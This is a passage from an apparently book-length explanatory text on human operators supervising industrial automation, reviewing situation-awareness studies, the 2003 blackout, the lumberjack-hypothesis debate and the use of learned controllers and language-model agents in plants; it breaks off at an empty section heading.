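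Several causes usually act together in a real incident, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested whether people lose situation awareness simply because a machine makes the decisions. Participants chose routes in a simulated car-navigation task, with or without an expert system, a program that makes choices using rules taken from human experts.

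The experiment compared five ways of dividing decisions between a participant and an expert system. In one condition, the participant decided without help. In another, the system made recommendations and the participant chose. In a third, the system chose but needed the participant's consent, and in a fourth, its choice stood unless the participant vetoed it. In the last, the system decided without the participant. The system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves.

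Participants who had worked with the automation took longer to make decisions after it failed, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Participants could still report the basic information but understood less well what it meant for the task. Their situation awareness declined less when they had kept more control over the decisions.

If the participants had stopped paying attention or checking, they should have known less of the basic information too. Endsley and Kiris therefore concluded that the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing, in which participants took in the information without having to use it to make a decision. The finding fits Bainbridge's account of working storage, because an operator who makes no decisions has no recent decisions to remember.

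The result shows that passive watching alone can reduce understanding. Boredom and complacency may still matter in industry, because a short experiment could not reproduce a twelve-hour night shift or ten years with a controller that almost never fails. The navigation task also included nothing like a leak that a controller was correcting for. In a plant, an operator who understands the process perfectly can still lack the reading that would reveal the fault.

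### How researchers measure situation awareness

The most common objective method of measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. The experimenter stops a simulation at an unexpected moment, hides the displays and asks the operator questions that test perception (such as what the level is), comprehension (whether the outflow exceeds the inflow) and projection (which tank will fill first). The experimenter then compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation.

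Kaber and Endsley used SAGAT with 30 university students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen. The students worked under ten divisions of labour between person and computer. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the experimenters stopped the simulation three times to ask questions. In the other two, the automation failed three times and the students had to do everything by hand for a minute.

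Measuring awareness and takeover in separate trials prevents the questions from disturbing the takeover, but it also means that nobody measured what a student knew when the automation failed. A design that scores well on awareness may still leave people slow to act. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people had higher situation awareness when the computer selected among the options, yet recovered worse from failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions. Whether such losses grow with the degree of automation is a separate question.

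SAGAT also favours what people remember over what they can find. An experienced operator may not remember the pressure in a vessel because it is always shown in the same corner of the screen. When the displays go blank, this operator gets the question wrong, although in normal work they could find the answer at a glance. Another technique, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the displays visible and measures how quickly people answer while they continue working, but a slow answer may mean only that the person was busy. Endsley compared the two methods in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, and found SAGAT more sensitive to differences between conditions, though SAGAT is her own technique.

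Asking operators to rate how well they understand the situation is simpler, but someone who has overlooked a fault does not know there is anything to report. Endsley examined the mismatch between these ratings and tested knowledge in another meta-analysis, *The divergence of objective and subjective situation awareness* (2020). Eye tracking does not rely on the operator's opinion. It can show that an operator looked at a gauge, but not whether the operator understood the reading.

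All these methods work better in a simulator than in a plant, where nobody can pause the process and the true state may be unknown. The researcher also has to choose the questions in advance. If the questions about the leaking tank covered only its level, an operator who knew the level but not that there was a leak would get full marks.

Stanton, a professor emeritus of human factors engineering at the University of Southampton, argues that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, not just to one person. He calls this distributed situation awareness. A control room may work well because the shift leader knows about the maintenance, the console operator knows the pressures, and each knows when to tell the other. Testing them separately would miss this coordination, and also the danger that each knows part of a diagnosis but nobody puts the parts together.

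### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, set up by the two governments, published its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* in 2004. Much of it concerns the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, where the alarm software had stopped working.

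The alarm software failed shortly after 2:14 p.m. The operators' screens still worked, but no new alarms appeared, and nothing showed the operators that the alarms had stopped. At 2:41 p.m., the main server running the software failed, and its backup failed 13 minutes later. The system automatically paged the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server by 3:08 p.m. The restart did not bring the alarms back, and the computer staff did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working.

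Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and switched off, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators would normally have received an alarm for each loss, but they received none. They also had no map board, a large wall diagram of the network that many control centres use, which might have shown them the outages.

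People outside the control room noticed the trouble before the operators did. A neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, called at 2:32 p.m. to ask about a line that had briefly switched off and on again, but FirstEnergy's operators had received no alarm about it. More calls followed after the lines began to fail. At about 3:42 p.m., almost an hour and a half after the last alarm, an operator told the computer staff that callers were reporting lost lines and that nothing on the computer seemed to be updating.

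Shortly before 4:06 p.m., another important line, Sammis–Star, switched off, and the failure spread far beyond Ohio. The Task Force concluded that operators could have averted the blackout by cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then. That would have meant deliberately blacking out many customers, a hard decision for people who believed the network was secure.

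Bainbridge had asked twenty years earlier who notices when the alarm system is not working properly. In a well-run control room, the absence of alarms usually means that all is well, so it gives operators little reason to investigate. She suggested "alarms on alarms" for events that operators must notice quickly. For example, the alarm system could send a test signal every minute to a separate device, which would sound if the signal did not arrive. This would have alerted the operators to the failure within minutes, even if they were not paying attention.

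The operators relied on the alarms because the control room was designed that way and because a person cannot continually inspect every line in a large network, so complacency is too simple an explanation. They did receive contrary evidence by telephone, but took a long time to conclude that their own system was at fault. Without an up-to-date picture of the network, they had little to check the computer's reassuring information against.

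The case also illustrates Stanton's argument. By about 3:10 p.m., the computer staff knew that the servers running the alarm software had failed, and the operators knew that a neighbour had reported an event for which they had received no alarm. Together, these facts suggested that the alarms had stopped. A SAGAT test then would have shown that the operators misunderstood the state of the network, but not that talking to the computer staff might have corrected them.

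### Autonomous mining equipment and remote ships

More recent industrial evidence comes from mining. Large mines now use driverless haul trucks, and drills that bore holes for explosives without an operator on board. People supervise the machines from a control room while others work or drive nearby. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues (2025) linked incidents reported with this equipment in Australia between 2010 and 2021 to loss of situation awareness, communication failures, excessive trust, workload and complicated interactions between people and machines.

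The controller of an autonomous truck fleet faces much the same problems as the operator of an older process plant, such as a refinery. But a refinery's equipment stays in place while the trucks move, so the controller also has to know where people are. If a truck stops, the controller may need to find out whether it has met an obstacle, lost its radio connection or detected a person. The driver of an ordinary vehicle nearby may need to know what the truck will do next. Either of them can misunderstand the situation even when the other understands it.

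The incidents show that these problems occur in working mines, but not how common they are or whether the mines would have had more or fewer accidents with drivers in the trucks. "Loss of situation awareness" means only that an operator did not know something important. An investigator still has to find out whether the operator was tired, trusted the machine too much, had been left with nothing to decide, or never received the information.

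Studies of remotely monitored ships suggest that experience helps. Saghafian and colleagues report that people who move from a ship to a control room find it harder to form an accurate picture, but that experienced operators are better at deciding which alarms matter and at avoiding unnecessary interventions. Those operators had formed their mental models at sea, so Bainbridge's concern about later generations of operators applies to ships too.

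## Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

In Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, participants understood less of the situation when an expert system had been making the decisions. If this loss grows with the degree of automation, a plant that automates more can expect better results on ordinary days and worse ones when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack hypothesis. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, explain the name with a comparison to trees: the taller they are, the harder they fall. (DOA is short for degree of automation.)

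According to the hypothesis, as the degree of automation rises, routine performance should improve and workload should fall, but operators should have less situation awareness and cope worse when the automation fails. In the tank example, an operator whose alarm breaks down has lost a warning but is used to finding causes and choosing responses, whereas an operator whose adviser breaks down has been following its recommendations for months. The operator with the adviser would therefore be faster on almost every shift, but slower than the operator with the alarm when the adviser failed.

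The degree of automation, meaning how much of the work a system does, is separate from the system's reliability. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiment on complacency varied how reliably an automatic system caught engine faults. A test of the lumberjack hypothesis has to vary the degree of automation and then make the system fail.

### Combining 18 experiments

Individual experiments had given conflicting results, so in 2014 Linda Onnasch of the Technical University of Berlin, Wickens and two colleagues combined them in a meta-analysis. They searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked other researchers for unpublished reports. They included only experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation that they could clearly rank. Eighteen experiments qualified, with tasks ranging from process control to aviation.

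Few of these experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with rankings. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by how well people performed. Conditions shared a rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated.

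Suppose people take over equally well after using an alarm or a diagnosis aid, but significantly worse after using an adviser. Of the three pairs of devices, one is tied, and in the other two the more automated device leads to the worse takeover. With the usual correction for ties, tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82. Tau would be the same whether the adviser's users were two seconds or two minutes slower, so it measures the direction and consistency of an effect, but not its size.

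| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---:|---:|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, but only the one for routine performance is convincing. Routine performance improved with more automation in 12 of the 16 experiments. Performance after a failure got worse with more automation in five experiments, improved in one and stayed practically the same in three. Workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four, and the average effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Situation awareness fell in five of 11 experiments and rose in two.

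The statistical tests also covered only effects in the predicted direction. This is legitimate for a hypothesis stated in advance, but it halves the p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect. If the tests had covered both directions, the results for failures and for situation awareness would both have had p-values above the usual 5 per cent limit.

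Onnasch and colleagues then looked for the level of automation at which the harm began. Six experiments compared automation that only gathers or interprets information with automation that also helps choose or carry out an action. In these experiments, more automation was associated with better routine performance (tau = +0.68) but worse performance after a failure (tau = −0.90). The proposed explanation is that people remember a situation better when they have had to choose a response to it. Onnasch and colleagues advised designers to keep operators involved in choosing and acting wherever a poor takeover would have serious consequences. They found no ideal middle level, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

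The advice is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 rests on only two of the six experiments, the ones that measured how people took over after a breakdown. Their values were −0.82 and −1, and the same three researchers, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, ran both. Two experiments from one group are not enough to establish where the boundary lies in a refinery.

The boundary may also be hard to recognise in practice. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI meant to support a decision often automates it unintentionally. If a diagnosis aid names the cause of a rising level and the operator stops looking for other causes, the aid has taken over more of the work than its designer intended. They have not tested this argument on operators.

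### Students and professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), objected that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex plants. Only four of the 18 experiments had participants other than students, and none of the four used plant operators. One used airline pilots, one used air traffic controllers, and two used military personnel. One of the military experiments involved tasks outside the participants' expertise, and the other involved an imagined future task.

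The four experiments show no consistent pattern. More automation improved the pilots' routine performance, worsened that of one military group and made no difference in the other two experiments. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers tested a takeover, and the degree of automation had no effect on the takeover. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence for the hypothesis in complex work. There is just as little evidence against it, since the only takeover experiment was done outside industry. Wickens and colleagues later agreed that the lack of studies with real operators was an obvious weakness.

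Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that levels of automation help designers of industrial systems. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil-services company Schlumberger, asked whether anyone present had found the concept useful for drilling automation, and nobody said yes. The concept may still describe a real risk, even if it is of little use to designers. Iversen and colleagues had reported a year earlier that the degree of automation was related to the risk of errors in training simulations of partly automated drilling.

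### A plant that started itself

Jamieson and Skraaning based their doubts on experiments at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which has a laboratory with nuclear plant simulators. They reanalysed several of these experiments in a 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*.

In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to 50 per cent reactor power. It did the control tasks and basic monitoring, and the operators helped when something failed. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, so the experimenters expected them to lose track of what was happening.

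Jamieson and Skraaning searched the records of the simulator runs for unusually poor results and had experts on the process examine them. The evidence included situation awareness scores, task performance, video, simulator logs and interviews. During the runs, a process expert had also pressed one button whenever a crew seemed to fall out of the loop and another when it recovered. The experts judged that crews were in the loop in 127 events and probably out of it in 17, and studied those 17 more closely. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

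This result is useful because the automation did far more of the work than in most laboratory tasks. The experimenters varied the staffing, the displays, the difficulty of the scenarios and how much of its workings the automation showed, but they did not vary the degree of automation, so no crew started the same plant by hand for comparison. A search for conspicuous lapses can also miss a small delay that affects every crew.

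A more basic problem is that the degree of automation describes a whole plant poorly. Jamieson and Skraaning's reanalysis of an older Halden experiment, from 1998, supports this. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified the experiment's six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check these classifications by measuring how often and for how long controllers, protections and automatic programs acted, and in some versions they subtracted the operators' manual work. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification of a scenario.

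### Four versions of a procedure

The experiment at the centre of the dispute compared versions of a single tool. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020, first published online in 2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant.

Eight crews worked with a computerised procedure system, software that guides operators through a procedure and can carry out some of its steps. Each crew used a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. In a periodic test of the pressure relief system, the crew spent about half an hour opening and closing 16 small pilot valves and checking that the larger relief valves had closed again. One relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met, and the crew was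 expected to close a separate block valve.

The scenario then became more demanding when a disturbance, such as a leak or the loss of a pump, triggered the relief system. An automatic reactor shutdown later triggered it again. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant. Each crew faced a different faulty valve and a different disturbance with each version of the software.

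The degree of automation had no significant effect on response time, workload or how well the crews handled the failure. Situation awareness rose with more automation, contrary to the hypothesis. Consistent with the hypothesis, however, operators' own ratings showed poorer cooperation with the system and more of the difficulties that come with being out of the loop when there was more automation.

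### Was it a proper test?

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. The stuck valve was a fault in the plant, while the procedure system worked as designed. To test the hypothesis, the experimenters should have made the procedure system disappear in the middle of the task, suggest a wrong step or fail to report a critical condition. A more automated aid that works correctly might even help a crew deal with a broken valve.

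If the tank's outlet blocks and a diagnosis aid correctly reports the blockage, the operator has to handle a plant fault, but the aid is working. If the aid reports a blocked outlet when the inflow has surged, the operator may waste time on the wrong repair. The lumberjack hypothesis is mainly about cases like the second, in which the aid's diagnosis is wrong.

The nuclear crews' situation lay in between. Their procedure system could not continue, so they lost some of its help just when they needed it. But it stopped at the step where the valve had failed, which gave them a clue, and it did not mislead them. Even Jamieson and Skraaning, who created the experiment, changed how they classified the result. In a table published in 2018, they entered the experiment under routine performance and left the column for takeovers empty. In the 2020 article, they treated the crews' performance as a response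 to failure.

Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. They questioned whether eight crews were enough to detect a difference. If the change in response time between two versions of the software varied among crews with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, an ordinary comparison of eight crews would have an 80% chance of detecting an average slowdown of about 70 seconds. It would miss a 30-second slowdown, which may matter in an emergency, roughly three times out of four.

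In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They estimated the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94 per cent, so it would very probably have detected an effect of the size they assumed. This makes a large effect unlikely in tasks of this kind, though a smaller one remains possible. The added data cannot answer the objection about the valve, however, because they come from the same failure.

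The rise in situation awareness is harder to interpret. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning had avoided pausing the simulator for questions because interruptions could disturb the crews' work. They also noted that the meta-analysis used loose measures too, counting errors such as following wrong advice as evidence of lost awareness. Both criticisms are fair. The crews' answers suggest that automation did not stop them from recognising which readings mattered, but the researchers did not ask whether they knew the current readings.

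The two sides also disagreed about the operators' ratings. Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more weight because they addressed the hypothesis most directly. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the ratings might reflect operators' dislike of the automation or unfamiliarity with it. The ratings cannot outweigh measured performance, but a designer should still take them seriously, because experienced operators may notice a difficulty before it is serious enough to show up in the results of eight crews.

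### What professional crews add

Licensed operators could handle automation failures better than students who learned the task that morning. Operators know how the plant behaves and have practised responding to faults. They also work in crews, so one member may notice what another has missed.

Teamwork is probably not the whole explanation. In another experiment from 2002, in a simulator at the French electricity company EDF, participants worked alone with automated procedures. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, more automation made routine work more efficient and had no effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. Any harm from automation may have been hard to detect, though, because most of the participants were engineers instead of licensed operators, and they were free to ignore the procedure system. Those who ignored it could hardly have become dependent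 on it.

The Halden crews also faced a stuck relief valve in every run. People often miss the first failure of an automatic system and then catch later ones because they have learned to expect them. The researchers pointed out that the crews had not simply learned the answer, since some never found the block-valve solution and others found it late. Even so, a crew that has seen several stuck valves in a short time is more alert to the next one than a crew that has not seen one for years.

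The student experiments and the simulator studies are also too short to show what happens when operators stop practising. The Halden crews used the most automated procedure for only one scenario and brought skills they had acquired before the experiment, so their results provide little evidence about Bainbridge's later generations of operators.

### What counts as an automation failure?

The argument over the stuck valve led to a wider dispute. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that researchers defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Experiments typically make an automatic function stop or give a wrong answer for no apparent reason. Three aviation events they reviewed had more complicated causes. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification of failures that would lead to more realistic experiments.

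Their classification separates the loss of a single automatic function from failures in the wider system, such as when a sensor sends false information to automation that is otherwise sound. It also includes poor interaction, such as when a controller changes mode without making this clear to the operator. Industrial cases fit these categories fairly well. FirstEnergy's operators lost an automatic function when their alarm software stopped. At Buncefield, a stuck gauge gave the alarms a false level reading. The controller that hid a leak by opening an inlet valve is also an example of failure in the wider system, although every part of the controller worked correctly.

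Under this broader definition, the stuck relief valve in the nuclear experiment is a reasonable choice of automation failure, because a broken component can prevent automation from doing its work. But the experiment did not test how operators respond when automation gives wrong advice without warning. An operator may cope well when a procedure stops at a broken valve but badly when the software silently skips a necessary step, so a result for one kind of automation failure should not be assumed to hold for the other.

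The journal published 15 commentaries on the article. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) attributes the problem to the display, because automation that works as designed can still contribute to an accident if people cannot tell what it is doing. In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), van Paassen, Landman and colleagues offer a complementary classification that compares how automation works with how people use skills, rules and knowledge.

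Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wants researchers to study how a whole system of people and machines responds, an idea close to Stanton's distributed situation awareness. But if this wider view leads researchers to count every poor result in a control room as an automation failure, they can no longer predict what such a failure will do. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, also sees limits to the concept of automation failure as the boundaries of the system expand, and recommends working with several definitions.

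Endsley renewed the criticism of the nuclear experiment in her commentary, including its awareness measure and small number of crews. Skraaning and Jamieson rejected her objections, leaving the disagreement unresolved. The two sides were closer to agreeing on the design of future experiments. Several commentators wanted more realistic failures, and none defended the sudden, unexplained breakdown as typical of real work. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed research on driving automation and found only two experiments that used failures of the wider system.

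The present evidence gives plant designers reason to be cautious about handing decisions to a machine, but it does not show that more automation always makes failures worse. A more informative experiment would have licensed crews work with several degrees of automation, measure their routine work, and then make the automation fail once, without warning. Different crews would face different failures, such as a lost function, a false sensor reading or plausible but wrong advice. By 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson were using the Halden project's simulator to study how nuclear operators respond to failures of the wider system.

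## What does AI change in the control room?

When the procedure software at Halden stopped at the stuck valve, a crew could find the reason in steps that engineers had written. Some plants now use controllers that learned their rules in a simulator, and assistants built on language models, AI that produces text. Comparing these tools with the controllers that plants already have is the easiest way to see what they change for an operator.

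### Controllers that engineers write

The level controller in the earlier tank example is a simple version of a PID controller, the most common kind in industry. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative, the three corrections it adds together:

*u* = *u*₀ + *P* × *e* + *I* × ∫*e* d*t* + *D* × d*e*/d*t*

Here *u* is the outflow the controller calls for, *u*₀ is the normal outflow, and *e* is the error, the measured level minus its target. The first correction depends on the present error, the second on the error accumulated so far, and the third on how fast the error is changing. *P*, *I* and *D* are fixed numbers, called gains, that an engineer chooses.

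Suppose *P* is 10, *I* is 2.5 and *D* is zero, as it often is for levels. When the inflow jumps from 20 to 25 cubic metres an hour, the level climbs from 2 metres to about 2.37 in two hours and then falls back. At the peak, the outflow is also 25, of which the normal flow accounts for 20, the present error for 3.7 and the accumulated error for 1.3. An engineer can break down any valve position this way. The operator only needs to know that a rising level opens the valve, and can change the target or switch the loop to manual if that response is wrong.

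Separate loops work less well when one change affects several quantities at once, as when extra steam alters the level, temperature and purity in a distillation column. Plants often use model-predictive control for such processes. At each step, a computer uses a mathematical model to predict how the process would respond to different sequences of moves over the next few hours. Among the sequences that stay within the plant's limits, it selects the one with the lowest penalty, makes only the first move, and repeats the calculation with fresh measurements. Engineers define the penalty. For the tank, it might be the sum, over all predicted steps, of *e*² + *w* × (Δ*u*)², where Δ*u* is the change in outflow at each step and a larger *w* discourages large changes more strongly.

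Suppose the tank is at its target level, and the controller has information that the inflow will rise to 35 cubic metres an hour for two hours, starting an hour from now. The fully open valve passes only 30, so a controller that waits will let the level rise by at least a metre, reaching the alarm limit of 3 metres. A model-predictive controller can raise the outflow to 25 straight away. The level then falls to 1.5 metres before the surge and peaks at 2.5 metres during it.

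An operator who does not know about the surge sees a valve opening for no apparent reason while the level drops below its target. A screen that shows the predicted level would explain why the valve is opening. It would also help the operator judge the controller, because the measured level will drift from the prediction if the outlet has partly blocked. Engineers can then repair the model, and the operator can tighten a limit or turn the controller off.

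### A controller that learns its rule

In 2022, operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, now owned by ENEOS Materials, were still adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The valves served a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The operators had to keep the column's level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. According to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the control-system maker Yokogawa, neither PID control nor "advanced process control", which includes methods such as model-predictive control, had fully solved the problem.

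Yokogawa and the plant's engineers trained a controller for the column by reinforcement learning. This method has three basic elements. The state is the set of readings the controller receives, the action is what it does with the valves, and the reward is a score for the result, calculated by a formula that engineers write. In training, the controller tries actions in a simulator and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that assigns an action to every state, so as to increase the total

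*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and *γ* a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With 15-minute steps and a *γ* of 0.99, a reward a day away counts for about 38 per cent of the same reward now.

Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute in Nara developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward the key to the method in Yokogawa (2023), *In a World First, Yokogawa's Autonomous Control AI Is Officially Adopted*. A small mistake in the reward can train the controller to hold the wrong level. Suppose the formula deducts one point for each tonne of steam and, every hour, ten times the square of the level error in metres. If running the column 20 centimetres too high saves half a tonne of steam an hour, the controller loses 0.4 points and gains 0.5, so training will favour a high level. The operator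 then sees a lasting error, which in an ordinary loop would suggest a fault. A model-predictive controller with the same scoring would behave the same way, but engineers could change the weights and see a different plan at the next step. To correct the learned controller, they have to change the reward and train it again.

At Yokkaichi, the engineers built the simulator from plant data and checked the trained controller's actions against their own knowledge of the process. If they found its behaviour hard to explain, they trained it again. For the next six months the controller only made recommendations, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system. It then began to move the valves itself, within limits set by ordinary written rules. The plant's alarms and interlocks remained active, and operators could stop the controller at any time.

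The controller ran the column for 840 consecutive hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that nobody had to take over and that all the product met its specification. The test continued through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C, and Sakura says the controller has been in routine use for more than four years. The companies report that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. Yokogawa specifies that this means the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it is not a saving for the whole plant. The comparison with manual control also cannot show how much a better conventional controller might have saved.

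The four-year run is the strongest evidence so far that a learned controller can work in a plant. It also reproduces one of Bainbridge's ironies. When operators stop the AI, they return to conventional operation, which on this column used to mean experienced people moving two valves. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, the AI has replaced about 140,000 adjustments that would have kept operators in practice. Handing the column back to them is therefore safe only if someone has kept that skill or the plant can shut the column down.

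### From one column to a gas plant and a reactor

Yokogawa has since applied the same algorithm to a larger process. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated learned controllers run the core of a unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. The unit absorbs these gases in a solution of chemicals called amines, then regenerates the solution with steam. *Aramco and Yokogawa Achieve a Major Milestone* (Yokogawa, 2025) reports that engineers trained the controllers in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system to use its safety functions. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, the interlocks remained intact.

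In October 2025, the company reported initial results from Fadhili in which the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, and operators intervened manually far less often. A detailed evaluation was still under way, and the company did not state how long the controllers had been running or what it had compared them with. These figures are measurements, but for those reasons they are much weaker evidence than the four years at Yokkaichi.

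Engineer Live also describes the algorithm as working "without predefined models". This is true only of the finished controller, which does not calculate predictions from a model as it runs. The simulator used to train it is a model of the plant. Any error in the simulator can end up in the controller's rule, where it is harder to find.

Researchers have explored neural networks for nuclear reactor control since at least the 1990s, according to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025). In several recent studies it reviews, learned controllers followed changes in power better than PID controllers with fixed gains. Fixed gains are a modest standard for comparison, because engineers can also adjust the gains to the reactor's condition or use model-predictive control.

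In 2026, a team in Idaho tested remote power control on a real reactor, PUR-1, at Purdue University in Indiana. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes PUR-1 as a small teaching and research reactor with three control rods. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) reports that the team adjusted the reactor's power by moving an auxiliary rod. The team first used an ordinary digital control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning. The laboratory does not specify whether the model positioned the rod itself or adjusted the loop that did.

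The task was to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady without anyone on site moving the rod by hand. The reactor's own safety system could override the commands throughout. The laboratory did not report how long the test lasted or how well the learned model performed against the ordinary loop. The test shows that the remote connection worked, but it provides little evidence about the benefits of learning.

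Purdue University reports that, in another experiment with PUR-1, an algorithm predicted changes in an indicator of the reactor's steadiness with 99 per cent accuracy. Controlling a reactor takes more than accurate predictions, because each action changes the readings the controller receives next. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* argues that a model can give numerically plausible answers and still be unable to produce a safe series of actions within the limits of how fast the equipment can move.

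One safeguard is to check each action before it reaches the plant. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025), a learned controller proposes power levels for a molten-salt-cooled reactor design, and a separate program checks them against operating constraints before passing on a target. Such a check stops proposals that break a known limit, but it still allows one that is within every limit and wrong for the situation, such as a reduction in cooling that would be harmless if a pump were not about to fail. It can also confuse the operator, who may see a small valve movement without knowing that the controller requested a much larger one.

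### Assistants that write and agents that act

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or part of one, given what came before. In a control room, software can supply the model with readings, alarms, procedures and old shift logs, and the model can write a summary or suggest a response. An assistant does only this, while an agent can also issue commands. Other software carries out the commands and returns the results to the model, which can then issue more commands without the operator.

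The American control-system maker Honeywell sells an advisory assistant called the Experion Operations Assistant. According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), it uses language models to analyse a site's accumulated knowledge together with live data and warn operators of trouble. Chevron and TotalEnergies tested it before its release in April 2026. Honeywell says that in these pilots it warned operators an average of 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm.

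The best-documented pilot was on a delayed coker at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. A delayed coker heats the heaviest part of crude oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. One aim of the pilot was to predict steam disturbances. According to Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies*, operators used to have too little time to turn off less important equipment when these disturbances occurred.

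Reports differ on how much warning the AI assistant gave operators at Port Arthur. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* gives Honeywell's average of 12 minutes over five predicted events, and Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* gives 10 to 18 minutes. The Honeywell article *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026) gives a maximum of 10 minutes, which cannot describe the same events as an average of 12. More importantly, five successful predictions do not show how many events the assistant missed or how many of its warnings were false, and the value of the extra minutes to operators depends on both.

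At Port Arthur, the operators still made every decision. Honeywell gave AI more control at the petrochemical company Borouge's site in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. There, Ford writes, an AI agent identified and corrected abnormal situations in a live plant with minimal operator oversight. He calls this closed-loop operation, meaning that the agent's corrections took effect without an operator entering them. Earlier automation left abnormal situations to people, so this is a larger change than automating another valve.

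The companies' announcements do not identify the unit, the kinds of fault, the length of the trials or the kind of AI model the agent used to choose corrections. Ford writes in general terms that such systems need clear limits on their authority and rules for when people or existing automation take precedence, but does not describe the limits at Ruwais. Readers therefore cannot tell from these accounts whether the agent diagnosed difficult faults or made routine adjustments to a few quantities.

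The best-known figures from Ruwais are estimates of potential, not measured improvements. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the announcement of the completed trials, says the results "indicate the potential" for up to 20 per cent more efficiency, 20 per cent less downtime and up to 15 per cent lower operating costs. Energy Connects' *Borouge completes AI proof of concept in Ruwais* dropped the word "potential", which made the figures look like achieved results. Borouge also has a separate project at Ruwais with Yokogawa, announced in August 2025 (Borouge, 2025), so a claim about "the AI at Ruwais" may refer to either project.

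*Honeywell Introduces Experion Cognition* (Honeywell, June 2026) describes a product based on this work, due for sale in the third quarter of 2026. It includes both the advisory assistant and agents that act on their own. The same screen may therefore show suggestions that await the operator's decision and corrections that the software has already made, and the operator will have to be able to tell them apart.

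### What an operator can check

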